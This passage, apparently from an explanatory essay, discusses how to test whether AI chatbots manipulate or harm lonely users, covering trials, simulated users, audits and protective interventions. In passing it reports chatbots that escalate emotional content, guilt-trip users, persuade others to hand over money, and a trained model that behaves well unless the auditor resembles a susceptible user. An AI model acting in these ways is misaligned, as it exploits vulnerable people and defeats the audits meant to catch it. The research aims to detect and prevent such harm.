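An experiment on manipulation could harm the lonely people it is meant to protect, though researchers have ways to reduce the risk. In the manipulation study, participants had to watch a debriefing video and take a comprehension quiz. Akbulut and colleagues ran a pilot with 119 people before Google DeepMind's personalisation trial, and changed the chatbot's instructions after noticing that it sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout their trial. But a lonely participant might still grow attached to a chatbot and then lose it when the study ends.

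If developers leave lonely people out of trials, those people will first use the chatbot after its release, when there is no debriefing and perhaps nobody watching for harm. That is a good reason to test the ordinary product with them, but a much weaker reason to expose them to a version that researchers have instructed to manipulate users, because they might otherwise never encounter one.

### What a company could do with the results

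A company could act on the results without knowing which of its users are lonely, because it could change the product for everyone. It could delay the release, make the chatbot less warm, or stop it from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye. For these decisions, the company needs to know how the lonely people in a trial responded.

To treat users individually, the company would have to ask them about loneliness or infer it from their messages. People may not want a company to guess their emotional state, and the guess would often be wrong. The company could also exploit lonely users with information it collected to protect them, for example by using it to sell them things. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that understands a user's emotional vulnerabilities could produce highly persuasive messages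 tailored to them.

Treating individual users differently can also be stigmatising and paternalistic. A chatbot might become colder towards someone because the software had classed them as lonely, and they might never learn why. Many lonely adults would resent this, especially if most lonely users came to no harm.

Changing the product for everyone avoids labelling anybody, but it can be paternalistic too. Nine users might lose a warm chatbot they enjoy so that a tenth user is protected. Whether this is reasonable depends on how serious the harm is. Preventing people from buying a little more tea probably doesn't justify making a chatbot duller, but preventing some of them from losing their savings may.

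Even a stratified assessment carries some risk of stigma and misuse. A finding that lonely people are easy to persuade could reinforce the idea that they are gullible, and would help dishonest sellers choose targets. As a compromise, companies could give regulators the detailed figures and publish only whether each group stayed within the limit. This would reduce the risk but make the results harder for independent researchers to check.

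### Reporting the spread of effects

A developer could try to avoid choosing groups by reporting how widely a chatbot's effects vary between people. However, researchers cannot directly observe its effect on one person. They see how that person's rating changed, but not how it would have changed without the chatbot.

In the earlier example, where some users shift by 2 points and others by 8, the effects have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If ratings vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the two sources of variation are unrelated, the standard deviation among people who talk to the chatbot is:

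√(20² + 1.8²) ≈ 20.08

A trial would need nearly half a million people in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a small increase. If researchers knew which group to examine, they could compare it directly with everyone else and would need only about 1,900 people in each condition.

The spread of outcomes is more useful when the harm is rare and dramatic. If several people in a trial gave all their bonus money to a chatbot and nobody in the comparison group did anything similar, a table of extreme outcomes would show the difference even if researchers didn't know what those people had in common.

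### Testing features of the product

Another option is to test how the chatbot behaves, regardless of who uses it. Kirk and colleagues scored models for relationship-seeking by having GPT-4.1 rate the models' replies to 100 prompts. A developer could repeat this test on every new version without recruiting participants, and a regulator could set a maximum score.

But no one can choose a sensible maximum for such a score until it has been linked to effects on people. It took a month-long trial to show that attachment peaked at moderate warmth. If lonely people became most attached at a different level of warmth, a maximum based on the average user would protect them poorly.

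### Simulated users

Simulated users cost less than human participants, and researchers can give them any vulnerability without putting a real person at risk. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play six characters who were thinking about or planning suicide. In 960 conversations with publicly available chatbots, the companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general models. The general models ranged from 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 12.0 for Grok 4.3, so testing only companion apps would have missed a general model with similar problems.

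All six characters were socially isolated, so the study cannot show whether isolation itself made the chatbots behave worse. Researchers could test this with pairs of characters who differed only in how isolated they were. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) collected 1,674 simulated dialogues with Replika and checked its characters against questionnaires for depression and anxiety. Researchers could use a loneliness scale in the same way to check how isolated their characters are.

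Simulations are less reliable as evidence of how people respond. In one OpenAI test, a model tried to persuade another model to give it money and succeeded up to 57 per cent of the time. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar task with people, and 32.4 per cent of the comparison group agreed to pay. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found the simulated users too cooperative, too alike in style and too positive in their feedback. A simulated lonely user might therefore accept advice that a real one would dismiss.

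*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users imitated some populations better than others, and did worst for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. This problem is especially serious for stratified assessment because, if a simulator also imitated lonely people badly, an apparent difference between lonely and other users could come from the simulator. Clinicians rated about 80 per cent of the exchanges in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study as broadly plausible or genuine, but a conversation can look real without being typical of the people it represents.

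### Monitoring use after release

Companies can also monitor chatbots after release. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches users in ordinary use. In their trial, only about 3.4 per cent of conversations in the hidden-persuasion group raised basic income, so an assessment of a single persuasive conversation would have greatly overstated the risk. Such monitoring could show whether chatbots have more opportunities to influence lonely users than other users.

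Velez and colleagues also suggest that independent auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its replies become more political. Such an audit could easily miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, because that model would behave well unless the auditor resembled a susceptible user.

Monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, and it is rarely possible to tell who is lonely from message records alone. A company could invite a sample of users to fill in a loneliness scale and share their conversations, as some participants did in the Character.AI survey. Volunteers may differ from other users, but asking for them would be less intrusive than trying to infer every user's loneliness.

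### Protections for everyone

A protection that works for all users might make it unnecessary to identify the vulnerable ones. Fan and colleagues tested a 15-minute exercise in which people act as a language model in training by choosing likely next words, imitating example answers and picking the replies that would earn the most reward. The researchers assigned 274 American adults to either this exercise or a video about the history of AI. The participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without a specific cause, or recommended a hotel.

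The exercise cut the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. The share of people persuaded fell by a smaller percentage. If the chatbot had persuaded half of those who watched the video, for example, it would have persuaded about 37 per cent of those who did the exercise.

The result was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the confidence interval runs from a 4 to a 65 per cent reduction in the odds. Participants also knew they would not lose real money. The exercise seemed to make them less likely both to donate to the charity and to pay the chatbot that gave no good reason, so it may build general resistance more than it helps people tell good requests from bad ones. Fan and colleagues did not test how long the protection lasted.

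A short warning may work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a chatbot tried to change their political views, some participants read that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that the information they give may be one-sided. The warning cut the shift in their views by 48 per cent without significantly reducing their trust in AI. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference.

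Warnings may be less effective in other settings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), more than half of participants chose a sponsored product even after learning that the chatbot would promote certain products.

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Orchinik and Rand report whether their protections worked for lonely people, and a protection can improve the average without helping the group most at risk. The table adds a protection that halves the shift in belief to the earlier example.

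| | Most users (90%) | Susceptible users (10%) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Protection works for everyone | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Protection works only for most users | 1 | 8 | 1.7 |

If the protection works for everyone, both groups fall below the limit of 5, and the developer doesn't need to identify susceptible users. If it works only for most users, the average still falls by about a third, but susceptible users are no safer. This could happen because a lonely person may know that a chatbot can be one-sided and still not want to argue with it. A developer that relies on a universal protection therefore has its own reason to test it on each group separately.

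### Whether the benefit is worth the cost

The cost of a stratified assessment depends mostly on how many extra people it needs. For their personalisation trial, Akbulut and colleagues aimed to recruit 380 people for each of three conditions, enough for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. To detect a difference of that size between the effect on the lonelier half of participants and the effect on the rest, they would have needed about four times as many people, or 3,420 more. At the trial's rates of pay, each person who finished would receive about $56, so the extra participants would cost roughly $190,000. That is a small sum for a large AI company but a serious obstacle for many university researchers. Comparing the loneliest sixth with everyone else, or looking for a smaller difference, would cost more.

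The evidence on loneliness is probably too weak to justify a much larger trial of a general assistant that argues about public policy. Adding the three questions to existing trials is still worthwhile, because if developers all used the same questions, researchers could combine individual answers from many trials and detect differences that no single trial could.

The case for deliberately recruiting lonely people to trials is stronger for companion apps. Users discuss personal matters with these apps, and companies sell the apps partly as a remedy for loneliness, so lonely people are an important part of the intended market. Developers should also measure depression, attachment anxiety and earlier use of companion apps in the same trials. Otherwise, they might attribute another factor's effect to loneliness and change the wrong feature of the product.
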